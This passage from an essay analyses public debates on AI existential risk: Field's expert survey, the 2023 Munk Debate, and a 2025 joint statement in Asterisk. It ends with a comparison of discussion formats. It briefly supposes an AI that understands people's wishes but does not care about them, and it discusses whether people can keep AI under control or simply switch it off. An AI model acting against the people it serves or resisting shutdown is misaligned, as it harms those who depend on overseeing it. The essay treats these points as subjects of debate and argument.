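Respondents who were familiar with safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who didn't. The seven safety researchers who answered could account for some of that difference, because their average response implies that none of them agreed. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, the figure for the rest of that group would be a little over 20%, still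 well below 41%.

Other links were weaker. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in opinion.

Field may be right that the cause is a gap in education. An engineer who knows the danger only from films about robots that hate people has rejected a scenario few researchers believe.

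But the same pattern would appear if reading never changed anyone's mind. Suppose that 50 of 100 experts are worried about AI and 50 are not, and that 15 of the worried ones read the literature because of their concern, while only 6 of the others read it. Of the 21 who know the literature, 15 are worried, or 71%. Of the 79 who don't, 35 are worried, or 44%. A survey would show that experts who know the literature are more likely to be worried, even though they were worried before they read it.

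Field's survey included a small experiment. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that didn't mention extinction. Respondents became slightly more concerned afterward, but the change was too small to rule out chance. If ignorance were the main cause of low concern, the warnings should have had more effect. However, only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and people learn little about a field from a few minutes of reading.

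The most concerned respondents, in turn, were slightly less familiar with machine learning. Field attributes this to their focus on future systems rather than present ones. A skeptic could instead say that people fear AI because they don't know how it works. Field's data support that explanation no better than they support the claim that skeptics would worry if they read more. Anyone who attributes one group's gap in familiarity to ignorance and the other's to a difference in focus is applying a double standard.

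Field meets the criterion of opening work to scrutiny because the paper includes the sampling method, the questions, a frank list of limitations and the tables that reveal the error in its abstract.

### The Munk Debate

On June 22, 2023, Bengio and Tegmark debated LeCun and Mitchell in Toronto on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short time for rebuttal, then all four talked for about 40 minutes.

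Before the Munk debate on artificial intelligence, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so people voted later by email. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of 3 percentage points and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, who opposed the motion. About 64% of voters therefore still supported it. An early report put final support at 61%, which would double the swing.

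A result this small is almost no evidence of who argued better. Even if 1,000 randomly chosen people had voted, chance alone could easily have moved the result by 3 points, and people who answer an email after a debate are not a random sample. The votes also don't support the announcement by Munk Debates (2023) that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions. If 10% of the audience had switched to LeCun and Mitchell's side and 7% the other way, the swing would be 3 points, but 17% would have changed their opinions.

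The speakers often talked past each other, partly because of the motion. LeCun argued that AI poses no existential threat because people will keep it under control. Bengio and Tegmark argued that people need to recognize the threat to control it. These positions are closer than they sound. Two people can agree that engineers are certain to repair a cracked bridge in time and still disagree about whether to call the crack a threat. The underlying question was how likely people are to keep AI under control, which LeCun and Russell had reached by the end of their 2019 exchange.

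The motion also specified no time frame. Mitchell said that dangerous AI would not exist in the foreseeable future, and all four speakers spent time on how soon machines would match people and whether language models would lead to that. None of this settles whether AI research poses a threat, since a danger can be a threat even if it is a hundred years away.

Mitchell argued that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people want. Bengio and Tegmark were worried about a machine that understands but doesn't care, the possibility the orthogonality thesis describes. Nobody on stage used that term or made the distinction clear enough for a newcomer to notice. Mitchell also said that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms such as misinformation. That might be a good reason to discuss something else, but it isn't evidence against the motion.

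The two speakers on the winning side disagreed about when human-level AI might arrive, but the two-team format made this hard to notice. LeCun thought it was possible within a couple of decades, by methods other than language models, and that people would make it safe. Mitchell thought it was much further away. If LeCun is right about the timing, Mitchell's main reassurance fails, and the side's case depends on his claim that people will make AI safe. A listener who was reassured by both had accepted two different forecasts, but neither speaker had any reason to point this out.

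Mitchell called her opponents' fears ungrounded speculation. This was rude, but she gave a reason, which was that researchers have wrongly expected human-level AI before. Those past errors support doubt about when it will arrive more than confidence that the danger is negligible.

### A joint statement

In 2025, five people from opposite sides published an article in the magazine *Asterisk* listing points they agreed on. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had worked on *AI 2027*. Narayanan and Kapoor had written "AI as Normal Technology", an essay arguing that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it.

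They agreed that AI is a normal technology in this sense and will remain one for some time, but that a much stronger AI able to do nearly everything people do would not be one if it arrived soon. They expected AI to reach top scores on most existing tests before long, but thought it might still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, that governments need to understand what the companies are doing, and that it would be bad for a company to secretly use AI to build ever better AI.

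The first of these agreements is the most useful because it turns a quarrel about what AI "is" into a question about whether and when a certain kind of AI will arrive. Much of the disagreement between *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" is over that question, and the two groups can agree on what to do if such AI arrives.

Like the 2023 statement on extinction, the list gives no probability of catastrophe, so a reader can't tell from it how far apart the two groups remain on that question. But unlike the people who signed the November 2026 statement on Anthropic for incompatible reasons that the text did not mention, these five said openly that they disagreed and tried to identify where. Each group approved the other's description of the shared ground, so Kokotajlo, Narayanan and Kapoor all meet the marker for describing opponents fairly here.

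### Formats and conduct

Surveys show people's opinions but almost nothing about their conduct, because respondents never face an objection. The other formats do show conduct, and participants behaved best when they had to restate an opponent's view, had days instead of minutes to reply, and had no audience vote to win.

Selection explains some of this. The Forecasting Research Institute picked cooperative people, and five writers who agree to draft a joint statement are already willing to be fair. It is better to compare the same people in different formats. Bengio and LeCun took part in both the 2019 thread and the Munk Debate. In the thread, Bengio summarized all three positions, LeCun corrected the summary, and LeCun eventually identified the exact point on which he and Russell differed. The discussion on stage never became that precise. This comparison covers only two people, in exchanges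 four years apart, but the setting probably changed more than their characters did.

The less public formats have drawbacks. The participants in the adversarial collaboration appear in the report under pseudonyms, so they could revise an estimate without embarrassment, but readers can't hold any of them accountable for it. A joint statement can also leave out whatever its signatories found hardest to discuss. A public debate at least makes well-known people face objections they didn't choose.

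Organizers could keep that advantage and borrow one rule from the video calls. Before rebutting an opponent's argument, each speaker would restate it, and the opponent would say whether the restatement was fair. At the Munk Debate this would have taken a few minutes and required Mitchell to say that her opponents feared a machine that understands people perfectly well.
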